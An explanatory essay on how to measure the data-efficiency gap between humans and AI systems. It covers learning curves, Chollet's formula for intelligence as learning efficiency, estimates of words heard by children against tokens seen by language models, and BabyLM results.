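# The data efficiency gap between humans and AI systems, and how to measure it

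## What it means to learn from less data

People learn language from far fewer words than AI systems do. By age 13, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens, the units of text a language model processes. A token is usually a word or part of a word, so the model processed roughly 330,000 times as much language as the child.

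Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, describes how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Experience can mean words heard, games played, hours of practice or attempts at a problem. A learner that needs ten examples to reach that level is ten times as data-efficient as one that needs a hundred. Some people care about data efficiency because good data is expensive and the supply of web text grows slowly. Others, following the AI researcher François Chollet, think intelligence consists of efficient learning. Estimates of the human advantage range from none to a factor of a million, largely because researchers count different things.

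### Fixing the level of skill

One could give two learners the same amount of experience and compare their skill, or fix the skill and compare the experience. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, does the latter, with this definition:

sample efficiency (task, score, algorithm) = 1 ÷ (samples the algorithm needs to reach that score on that task)

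Dorner's reason is that scores are hard to interpret. An extra hundred points may be trivial in one video game and require mastery in another. A doubled score doesn't necessarily mean doubled ability, but needing twice as many samples to reach the same score does mean half the efficiency.

The same idea appears across machine learning. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which deals with machines that are slow, fragile or expensive to run, measures data efficiency as the amount of data a method needs to pass a performance threshold. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, count the labelled examples a model needs to reach a desired performance. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, compare two recipes for training language models by how much more text the weaker one would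 need to match the other.

A learning curve, which plots skill against experience, shows why any such figure depends on the level chosen. The idea goes back to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 described how many repetitions a person needs to memorise longer and longer lists of meaningless syllables. Ebbinghaus tested recall of the same list the person had practised (Viering and Loog, 2021, *The Shape of Learning Curves*), whereas learning curves in machine learning usually track performance on new cases.

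Take an invented card game with scores from 0 to 100, and two invented learners. After n games the person scores 100 − 100/√n and the machine scores 90 − 90/∜n. Both score zero after the first game, both improve quickly and then slowly, and the machine levels off at 90. Solving for n gives the number of games each learner needs (rounded here):

| Score to reach | Games for the person | Games for the machine | Machine ÷ person |
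|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 26 | 6 |
| 75 | 16 | 1,296 | 81 |
| 85 | 44 | 105,000 | 2,400 |
| 88 | 69 | 4.1 million | 59,000 |
| 95 | 400 | never | no value |

The two learners are the same in every row, yet the person comes out six times as efficient if the bar is set at 50 and 59,000 times as efficient if it is set at 88. At 95 there is no ratio, because the machine never gets there, however many games it plays. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) calls the value toward which a curve converges its limit performance, and the flat stretch at the end its plateau. Comparing the learners at equal experience would not help much either. After 16 games the person has 75 points and the machine 45, and it is unclear what a 30-point difference means.

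The ratio also changes with the target score in real comparisons. In *Realistic Actor-Critic*, a paper on training simulated robots, a rival method needs about 9 times as much practice as the new one to bring a four-legged robot to a low score, 17 times as much for a middling score and 12 times for a high one. The paper gives no high-score figure for three other methods.

Curves can also cross, so that one learner is ahead on little data and behind on a lot. A single summary number hides this. One popular summary is the area under the learning curve, which is the average skill over a range of data sizes. Je and Raffel use a version of it:

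AUC = (1/N) × the sum of f(n) for n from 0 to N

Here N is 5,000 examples, and f(n) is the model's skill after n examples. On this scale, 0 is the model's performance before any examples, and 1 is human-level performance (or the best result observed, if that is higher). An area near 1 means the model gets good after few examples. Viering and Loog warn that using the area assumes every data size is equally likely, and that the area cannot distinguish between two methods whose curves cross.

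### Orders of magnitude

Since the ratios vary so widely, it is convenient to state the gap in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

gap = log₁₀(experience of the machine ÷ experience of the human)

A gap of 1 means that the machine had ten times as much experience as the human, and a gap of 4 means that it had 10,000 times as much. A gap of 0 means that they had the same amount, and a negative gap means that the machine had less. For the child and DeepSeek's model, 33 trillion divided by 100 million is 330,000, so the gap is the base-10 logarithm of 330,000, or about 5.5.

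Because the gap is measured on a logarithmic scale, even rough counts can be informative. Tokens and words are different units, for example, but if a token averages three quarters of a word, the gap only falls to 5.4 orders of magnitude. Doubling the child's word count lowers it by another 0.3, so a factor of two rarely changes the conclusion.

A more serious problem with the 5.5 figure is that it doesn't compare the learners at the same level of skill. DeepSeek's model can write software and answer questions on subjects that few 13-year-olds have studied. It may also have matched a 13-year-old's grasp of grammar long before it finished training on 33 trillion tokens. The figure compares the experience each learner received, which may be much more than it needed to reach a given level of skill.

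### How a current model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. DeepSeek's model has 1.6 trillion of them, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Training adjusts the parameters in stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account of these stages.

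Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. It repeats this over web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The K2 Team trained its largest model, which has 379 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens in this way, and then on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material in a stage the team calls mid-training. The team's pretraining data includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, produced by automated pipelines. The model's average prediction error is its loss, which is the "skill" that Kim and colleagues hold fixed when they compare recipes.

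The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, such as finding a fact with a search engine. A verifier scores the outcome, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in training makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of their largest model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and merged them into one. They finished with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on demonstrations of good work. DeepSeek also trained specialists, but fine-tuned them on demonstrations first and afterwards trained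 a single model to imitate them all.

Unlike training, in-context learning happens while someone is using the finished model and leaves its parameters unchanged. The user puts instructions, worked examples or a manual into the model's input, and the model uses them in its answers. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3 this way, giving it each task purely as text. DeepSeek's current model accepts up to a million tokens of input. The model loses what it learned from the input once the input is gone, unless the harness (the software around the model) has saved notes.

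### The training gap and the adaptation gap

The data efficiency gap between an AI system and a person can thus mean two things. The training gap is the ratio of all the experience that went into the system to all the experience the person has had. The 5.5 orders of magnitude figure is a training gap. For a single unfamiliar task, the adaptation gap is the ratio of the new experience a trained system needs to the new experience an educated person needs.

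One system can have a huge training gap and a small adaptation gap. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) describes language models as many orders of magnitude less efficient than people in pretraining, and as much more efficient in context but still substantially behind people. The adaptation gap can also depend on whether a model learns in context or through fine-tuning. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, people took ten rounds of practice to pass 90% accuracy on a short list of made-up facts from Han and McClelland (2025). Models passed it within two rounds in context and after 35 rounds of fine-tuning, so the gap was about −0.7 in context and +0.5 with fine-tuning.

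*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes from cases like these that data efficiency is poorly defined until one specifies the learner's priors, meaning what it already knows or assumes before it starts the task. The same network can need far more data to learn a task when it starts from random parameters than when it starts from pretrained ones. Je and Raffel similarly note that fine-tuning can take orders of magnitude less task-specific data than training from scratch.

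Patel is more skeptical of how much pretraining helps, arguing that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to pick up a new programming language, yet AI developers still pay hundreds of experts to produce practice material for each skill they want a model to have. If that is right, the adaptation gap is also large, at least for skills that have to be stored in the model's parameters. Training totals cannot settle this disagreement, which requires measuring how much data educated people and pretrained models each need to learn something new.

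Which gap matters depends on what one wants to know. The training gap matters to a developer planning to build a model from scratch, while an employer who wants to know whether a finished model could handle an unusual task that nobody prepared it for would be more interested in the adaptation gap.

### Four choices behind every measurement

Measuring either gap requires choosing a level of skill, a unit of experience, a starting point for counting and a human for comparison. Published figures do not always make these choices explicit.

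Besides the level of skill, it matters that both learners take the same test. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, observes that researchers often test models on complex reasoning but give children simple tasks with a lot of support. This mismatch could explain part of the apparent gap. Frank still expects a gap under matched tests, because human adults pass most of the tests for language models despite having met far less language.

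The choice of unit can change the result a lot. In one of their recipes, Kim and colleagues train a small model for 16 passes over the same 200 million tokens. The model has had 200 million tokens of experience if repeats don't count and 3.2 billion if they do, a difference of 1.2 orders of magnitude. Reinforcement learning raises the same question, since a thousand attempts at one problem could count as one item of experience or as a thousand. For people, we have to decide whether to count only words or also everything a child sees and touches.

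How much data a learner has used depends on when the count starts. Suppose a 30-year-old learns to hold a conversation in Spanish from 200 hours of lessons. Counting from birth instead of the first lesson, at 16 waking hours a day, raises the total to about 175,000 hours, nearly 900 times as much. A model's data can likewise be counted from its first token of pretraining or from its first example of the new task. The largest gaps come from counting only the lessons for the person but the entire training run for the machine. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes this criticism of most of the comparisons that yield shocking ratios.

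People also differ greatly. Frank's low and high estimates of the words a 20-year-old has met are more than a factor of ten apart, and the standard of skill varies widely depending on whether the comparison is with a beginner, a typical adult or a professional. Some people never learn the task at all. Han and McClelland excluded 18 of their 72 participants for failing to reach 80% accuracy in the learning stage. That was reasonable for studying how people generalise from what they have learned, but it would be a problem for measuring data efficiency. Like the machine at 95 points in the card game, those participants have no figure for the practice they need, and averaging over everyone else makes people look like faster learners than they are.

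## Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency, and his estimate of the gap

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a machine's skill at a task shows little about its intelligence, and proposes measuring how efficiently it acquires new skills. A person who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the person must have learned it with general abilities that would also help in learning other things. The same inference fails for a chess program, whose skill may come from rules its engineers wrote or from more practice games than anyone could play in a lifetime. If Chollet is right, a gap in data efficiency is a gap in intelligence, provided one counts experience as he does.

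### Buying skill with priors or data

Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill for a machine with prior knowledge or with data. IBM's engineers used prior knowledge when they wrote a search procedure and knowledge of chess into Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People need planning, memory and study to play at that level, and many researchers in the 1970s assumed a machine would too. Deep Blue did not need most of these, and researchers learned little about human thought from building it.

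To show what data can achieve, Chollet describes a very simple program that stores each situation it encounters together with a good response. Given a new situation, it reuses the response to the most similar stored one. More data does not make the program better at handling situations unlike those it has stored. But if its developers can generate unlimited practice data, as they can for any video game, the stored situations will eventually cover almost everything that can happen, and the program will play superbly.

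Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players at a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champion players took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

In a 2025 talk, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet compared skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads. Cases like Five support this distinction by showing that a machine can be very skilled but adapt poorly, but they don't show that intelligence is only efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his definition, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning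 is one way intelligence shows itself. Chollet writes that many definitions may be valid and that his is not the "one true" definition. He wants one that researchers can use to tell whether they are making progress.

### The formula

The formalism separates a learner from the programs it produces. In each round of training, the task presents a situation, the learner generates a program to respond to it, the task returns a score and feedback, and the learner updates itself. When training ends, the learner produces a final program, which Chollet calls a skill program, and the tester runs it on new situations without further help from the learner. Skill is the program's average result on this test. When a company trains a neural network to play one video game, the training algorithm is part of the learner and the finished network is the skill program. On this view, Five won through the skill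 of the finished network, and any intelligence was in the process that produced the network.

Chollet measures the learner's information with algorithmic information theory. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols, H(s), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a low complexity because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because they have no pattern that a shorter program could use. The relative complexity H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that prints *a* when given *b* as input. If *b* contains most of *a*, the relative complexity is small. Since a program is a string, H can also express how much of a task's solution a learner already has.

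With slightly simplified symbols, Chollet's measure of intelligence is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × sum over C of ( p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ) ]

The average is taken over a chosen set of tasks, called the scope. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value someone places on solving it. Fixing θ is like fixing a score and counting the samples needed to reach it. Chollet also gives a version that uses the highest skill the learner can reach, but he finds the threshold version more useful in most cases.

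C is a curriculum, meaning the full sequence of situations, responses and feedback in one course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The same learner may do well under a good teacher and badly under a poor one, so the formula averages over curricula. Only curricula that bring the learner up to the threshold enter the sum, so a learner that reaches it half the time gets half the credit. A learner that never reaches it scores zero, so the machine in the card game that never reached 95 points would still be included in the comparison at that threshold.

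GD is generalisation difficulty, or how different the test is from the training:

GD = H(solution | training solution, initial learner) ÷ H(solution)

The solution here is the shortest program that reaches the threshold on the test, and the training solution is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations. (The paper describes GD as the fraction of the solution that the training solution explains, but the formula gives the fraction left unexplained, which is what the argument requires.) In Chollet's example, a learner has seen two labeled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test point −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that remembers both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. If the short rule still works on the test, the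 task has a GD of zero, and solving it earns no credit.

This formula includes the initial learner because engineers may have anticipated the test and built in some of what the learner would otherwise have had to work out.

P stands for priors, the share of the solution that is already in the learner before training:

P = [ H(solution) − H(solution | initial learner) ] ÷ H(solution)

Only relevant knowledge counts. A learner with an encyclopedia built in has almost no priors about a card game that the encyclopedia doesn't cover.

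E stands for experience, which Chollet adds up step by step:

E = sum over steps of [ H(solution | learner) − H(solution | learner, new data) ] ÷ H(solution)

Each term is how much the new data could reduce the learner's uncertainty about the solution if the learner used that data perfectly. Chollet summarizes the formula as the rate at which a learner gains new skill from its prior knowledge and experience, on valuable tasks that require adapting to uncertainty.

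### Three learners with equal skill

In an invented example, the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 200 bits of it, so P is 0.2 for both. A course of ten lessons covers the other 800 bits, 80 per lesson. GD is 0.5, ω and θ are 1, and training always succeeds.

Both learners end with the same skill. The fast learner absorbs each lesson completely the first time. It receives 800 bits of new, relevant information, so E is 0.8. The slow learner absorbs only 8 bits each time it sees a lesson, so it needs to see every lesson ten times. The first showing contains 80 bits it doesn't have, the second 72, the third 64, and so on down to 8. These add up to 440 bits per lesson and 4,400 for the course, so E is 4.4.

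Engineers give a third learner 900 of the solution's 1,000 bits as priors, and it learns the last 100 from two lessons. Because it starts with 90% of the solution, GD can't be higher than 0.1.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Preprogrammed learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons sat through | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Experience (E) | 0.8 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.5 | at most 0.1 |
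| GD ÷ (P + E) | 0.50 | 0.11 | at most 0.10 |

The preprogrammed learner gets the lowest score, although it needs the fewest lessons and would rank first by that count alone. Its priors and experience add up to 1.0, the same as for the fast learner, so the difference between their scores comes entirely from GD.

The slow learner took ten times as many lessons as the fast one, but had only 5.5 times as much experience in Chollet's sense, and its intelligence score is 4.6 times lower. In orders of magnitude, the gap is 1.0 in lessons, about 0.74 in experience and about 0.66 in intelligence.

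### Why a token count is not a reading of the formula

Chollet explicitly excludes noise and redundant repetition from experience, so repetition counts only if the learner still has something to gain from it. If the fast learner had to sit through the 10-lesson course nine more times after mastering it, it would have attended 100 lessons, like the slow learner, but its E would still be 0.8. Its E would also stay the same if the school instead added 990 lessons on unrelated subjects to the original 10, making the number of lessons a hundred times higher.

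Counts of tokens or hours include all of this. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens cover chemistry, court rulings, computer code and much else. Measuring the model's experience of one task, such as forming the past tense in French, would require finding the tokens that bear on French verbs and working out how much of their information was new to the model. The figure of 5.5 orders of magnitude between the model and a 13-year-old doesn't include this calculation. Neither does Patel's comparison on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which puts the difference in tokens at close to a million-fold.

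The gap in Chollet's sense could well be smaller than the token ratio, because most of the training text is irrelevant to any one task and because children also learn from what they see and do. It could also be larger, because developers select text for quality, and a page of a grammar book may contain more relevant information than an hour of conversation. Without a way to measure relevance, we can't tell which figure is larger or by how much.

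The formula also leaves out time. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates the definition as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required. "Speed" is misleading if it is taken to mean elapsed time, because in the 2019 formula a learner that thinks for a year about ten examples scores the same as one that thinks for a second, if everything else is equal. Chollet lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as factors others could add.

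### How large Chollet says the gap is

Near the end of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, in a chapter that covers developments up to 2025, Chollet calls current deep learning models terribly inefficient. He writes that gradient descent (training by small parameter adjustments, as in pretraining) needs "many orders of magnitude more data than humans" to arrive at clean abstractions.

The statement contains no number, so it fits a gap of three orders of magnitude as well as one of six. In the chapter, Chollet also doesn't tie it to a task, specify whether the unit is words, images or hours, or explain how he arrived at it. It is best read as a judgement about a training method, and it doesn't help in choosing between other people's estimates. The Decoder's report of the 2025 talk covers much of the same argument but also gives no figure for the gap.

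The chapter does contain two thought experiments with rough quantities. In the first, Chollet writes that a neural network learning to land a rocket on the moon by trial and error would need tens of thousands or even millions of launches, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few. The ratio is roughly four to six orders of magnitude. But nobody ran this experiment, and the human count leaves out the engineers' education and the centuries of observation behind the physics they studied. In the second, a network learning to walk through a city would have to die many thousands of times before it avoided cars, while people learn to avoid them without dying, so the human count is zero and the ratio is undefined.

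Two other large factors in the chapter measure the growth of AI systems, though they are easy to mistake for estimates of the gap between AI systems and people. Chollet writes that models have become four or five orders of magnitude larger since 2017, when he began to point out their weaknesses. He also writes that language models grew by a factor of 50,000 between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025.

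Chollet uses the factor of 50,000 to argue that more data and larger models did not produce more adaptable ones. Over that period, the models' score on ARC-AGI-1, his test of unfamiliar puzzles, rose from 0% to only around 10%, while people easily score above 95%. His explanation is that a trained network works much like the program that reuses the most similar stored response, handling what lies close to its training data. He therefore says that language models need "a *dense sampling* of absolutely everything there is to know", and that humans don't work like this (quoted in the LessWrong post *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*).

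According to the post, Chollet treats a difference of degree as one of kind. He contrasts a smart child with a mediocre one, and the post suggests that GPT-4 could be the mediocre child and GPT-6 the smart one. If the objection is right, the gap is not a fixed property of gradient descent, and later models might need less data for the same skill. Chollet's account of later developments gives the objection some support. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, and 88% with much more computing power. *Deep Learning with Python* calls this the first sign of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model. However, Chollet credits the change to adaptation during the test, not to larger training runs.

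The o3 result also shows that "many orders of magnitude" is a claim about the training gap. A person and the model see the same few demonstrations of each puzzle, so on puzzles that both solve, there is no visible adaptation gap in the number of new examples, however large the training gap is. Chollet's complaint about o3 is its cost, which he puts at more than $20,000 per puzzle for the higher score. He now writes that intelligence means getting results with as few resources as possible, which is a broader standard than the 2019 formula, under which o3's computing bill would not affect its score.

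### Why nobody can compute the score

Algorithmic complexity is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest one that prints a given string requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general method for telling whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Compressing a string gives an upper limit on its complexity, but that doesn't help much here, because priors and experience are differences between two complexities. Subtracting one upper limit from another can give a result that is too high or too low, and the researcher would not know which. In the example above, the true values were 1,000 bits for the solution and 800 for the part the learner lacked, which made P 0.2. If compression gave 1,200 and 800, the estimate of P would be 0.33. If it gave 1,000 and 950, the estimate would be 0.05.

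Complexity also depends on the programming language, up to a constant. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but one of a few hundred bits could badly distort the measurement for a task with a 1,000-bit solution. For most tasks that people care about, the shortest solution is also unknown. For example, nobody knows the shortest program that translates as well as a competent translator.

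Chollet anticipates some of this. He suggests that developers could aim for a "computable approximation" of the formula, and says that its main value is a change of perspective, with practical rules for evaluating AI systems. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* similarly notes that the terms can be quantified in different ways. This is a reasonable defence of the definition as a guide for research, but a weaker one of it as a measurement, because two approximations could rank the same two systems in opposite orders, and no one could use the formula to tell which was right without computing it.

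### Who chooses the tasks

Whoever uses the formula chooses the value ω of each task, and that choice can change which learner scores higher. For example, one learner might score 0.5 on grid puzzles and 0.1 on translation before weighting, while another scores 0.2 and 0.4. If ω is 2 for puzzles and 1 for translation, the first learner averages 0.55 and the second 0.40. If the two values are swapped, the first averages 0.35 and the second 0.50.

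Chollet accepts that these values are subjective, and argues that any measure of intelligence has to make such a choice. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that any two optimisation algorithms do equally well on average across all possible problems, so an algorithm that does better on some problems must do worse on others. The same applies to people, who are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but do worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb when asked for the longest route. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness, since a fit person can do many things on Earth but would still die on Venus. He therefore chooses tasks that matter to humans, unlike researchers who look for a universal scale of intelligence.

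The theorem does show that a measure of intelligence must be limited to some range of tasks. It doesn't determine which human tasks to include or how to weight them, and there is no obvious way to weight solving puzzles against holding a conversation or driving a car. A gap measured on a specific task is easier to interpret than a single figure for intelligence as a whole.

Averaging over tasks causes another problem. The paper defines a system's scope as the valued tasks it can learn. If each system's average covered only its own scope, a machine that could learn just one task, but learned it very efficiently, would outscore a person who could learn thousands of tasks moderately well. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* concludes from the definition that more intelligence implies more generality, but this holds only if all systems are compared on the same broad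 set of tasks. Chollet requires comparisons to use a shared scope and a threshold that every system can reach. These requirements exclude tasks that only people can learn, which makes the machine look better than it is.

### What counts as a prior

Priors are the hardest part to determine for today's systems, because it is unclear whether pretraining belongs to P or to E. For simplicity, Chollet assumes that a learner starts each task with only what its designers built in, though he says the formalism could be extended to lifelong learning. But a language model has already read trillions of tokens before it starts a new task. Suppose a model has no priors before training, gets 800 of a solution's 1,000 bits from pretraining and the other 200 from a few examples, and learns everything the first time it sees it. Its score depends on where the count starts. If the count starts from the untrained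 network, P is 0 and E is 1.0, so a GD of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5. If it starts from the pretrained model, P is 0.8 and E is 0.2. The sum is still 1.0, but GD and the score can now be at most 0.2.

This is another form of the choice between the training gap and the adaptation gap. It also arises for people, since we could apply the formula to a newborn or an educated adult.

Chollet's treatment of innate learning strategies, such as the expectation that events have causes, is also in some tension with his formula. He says that these strategies are part of intelligence and that a test should not correct for them, as it should for innate knowledge about objects or numbers. But P covers everything in the initial learner, including its method of learning, so the formula cannot exclude the strategies from the correction. Chollet concedes in a footnote that the line between strategies and knowledge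 is partly subjective. The brain's machinery for navigation, for example, could count as knowledge of space or as a way of learning about it.

Chollet considers it generally impractical to quantify priors in full, so he recommends instead comparing only systems with similar priors, on tests that list the priors they assume. He built ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1, along these lines. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has three tries to apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be new to both the test-taker and its developers, and to require only basic notions of objects, goals, counting and geometry, which Chollet thinks people are born with.

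Chollet also writes that systems with more extensive priors than a test assumes should not take it. A strict reading could exclude every language model, since all of them have learned far more than a newborn's notions of objects and numbers. If only relevant priors count, knowledge of court rulings would not disqualify a model from a test of grid puzzles. But pretraining data also contains puzzles, geometry and programs that manipulate grids, and it is hard to say how much these help.

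ARC also departs from Chollet's rule for fair comparisons, which is to fix a level of skill and compare how much experience each system needs to reach it. ARC instead fixes the experience, at about three demonstrations per puzzle, and scores the share of puzzles solved. If a machine solves 10% of them and a person 95%, the person is better at learning from three examples. But the scores don't show whether the machine would have needed ten examples or ten thousand to match the person, so they can't measure the gap in orders of magnitude.

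## Counting words: children and language models

Language is a convenient place to measure the gap, because researchers can estimate how many words a person meets and AI developers often publish how many tokens they trained on. Patel's estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* starts from 2,000 words an hour, heard or read. With 16 waking hours a day, the total by age 18 is:

2,000 words × 16 hours × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 210 million words

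Patel rounds this to 200 million. The hourly rate seems reasonable for a child in a talkative home. It comes to 11.7 million words a year, and *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 10 million a year around one American infant.

Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens. Dividing by 200 million gives a ratio of 75,000, or 4.9 orders of magnitude. Patel says today's leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference close to a million-fold. That is true only toward the top of the range, since 10 trillion tokens gives a ratio of 50,000 and a ratio of one million requires 200 trillion.

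### Why the estimates differ

In 2023, Frank estimated the gap between language models and children at four or five orders of magnitude. Frank's upper estimate for speech is a million words a month, almost exactly Patel's rate. The lower estimate, for children who grow up hearing little language, is 100,000 a month. Frank also assumes that a keen reader reads two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years, which brings the upper estimate for a 20-year-old to 400 million words.

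The table divides the training data of three models by these totals, using Frank's figure of 500 billion tokens for GPT-3. The entries are orders of magnitude.

| Person | Words met | GPT-3 (2020) | Llama 3.1 (2024) | DeepSeek-V4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year-old, low | 6 million | 4.9 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| 5-year-old, high | 60 million | 3.9 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| 20-year-old, low | 30 million | 4.2 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
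| 20-year-old, high | 400 million | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.9 |

The gap varies by up to 1.8 orders of magnitude depending on the person, and by just as much depending on the model. Frank's figure is lower than most current ones mainly because the models of 2023 had less training data. Newer models can also do far more, so the gap's growth since then doesn't mean that training methods became less efficient.

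An older figure can easily remain in use after the models it describes have been replaced. *Brains over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, reports that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 11.7 million words a year, that is 1.1 trillion words, about a thirtieth of what DeepSeek used.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, gave a much lower figure in 2026, of about a thousand. In the table, only GPT-3 and a very well-read adult are that close together. Getting a factor of a thousand for a current model requires counting either less of the model's training or more of the person's experience. Patel, for example, estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood if everything they see and hear counts. Counting sights and sounds as well as words can therefore shrink the gap from 500,000 (100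 trillion divided by 200 million words) to a thousand (100 trillion divided by 100 billion tokens).

### Models trained on a child's number of words

The ratios above compare totals, not the experience needed to reach the same skill. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, instead limits the number of training words and tests what a model can learn from them. One track allows 100 million words and another 10 million.

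Entrants can assemble their own text or use the organisers' collection. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 100-million-word version contains 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's books and 20 million from film subtitles. Most of the rest is simplified Wikipedia articles and adult dialogue. Since 2025, entrants have been able to train on at most a billion words in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller one, counting repeats, which amounts to ten passes over the text. The organisers considered dozens or hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child, and wanted teams with little computing power to be able to compete.

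The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model it reviewed, GPT-BERT, scores 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. GPT-BERT won the 2024 BabyLM challenge and learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. People score about 90% individually and 96% when their answers are pooled.

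These scores allow a rough estimate of the gap at equal skill. Ten times as much text raised GPT-BERT's score by 5 points. If every further factor of ten added another 5, the model would need about 630 million words to reach 90%. Bazin and colleagues cite studies in which children process grammar like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. The model would then need about 13 times as many words as a child, a gap of 1.1 orders of magnitude. To reach 96%, it would need 10 billion words, a gap of 2.3 orders of magnitude. If ten passes over the text count as ten times the experience, each gap would be 1.0 order of magnitude larger.

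Even the highest of these, 3.3, is far below the 5.8 orders of magnitude between the same five-year-old and DeepSeek's training data. The estimate probably understates how much data the model would need, though, since it extends a line through two points and learning curves tend to flatten. But other evidence suggests that a model can do well on BLiMP without trillions of tokens. Charpentier and colleagues report that some entries limited to 100 million words did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

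### What the small models don't learn

BLiMP mostly covers common grammar. The small models do much worse on rarer constructions that linguists have long used to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar. For example, to turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first "is" instead would produce "is the boy who smiling is happy?" Bazin and colleagues found that models with GPT-2's design, which dates from 2019, hardly beat chance on such questions, and did no better with 50 million words than with 10 million. These results don't show how much text would be enough, so no ratio can be calculated.

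World knowledge is another weak point. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports scores under the latest round's rules for models trained on 100 million words. The table shows the GPT-2 baseline and the best score from the paper's new models, which learn during training how to split words into tokens.

| Test | Chance | GPT-2 | Best new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50.0 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
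| Basic world knowledge (EWoK) | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Passing properties from a category to its members (COMPS) | 50.0 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Remembering which objects are in which box | 20.0 | 16.9 | 22.3 |

The models learned a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but almost nothing about what the words describe. A school-age child would find many of these questions easy. The same pattern appears in a test of conversation that Charpentier and colleagues chose for an award. Models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the usual rules of helpful conversation.

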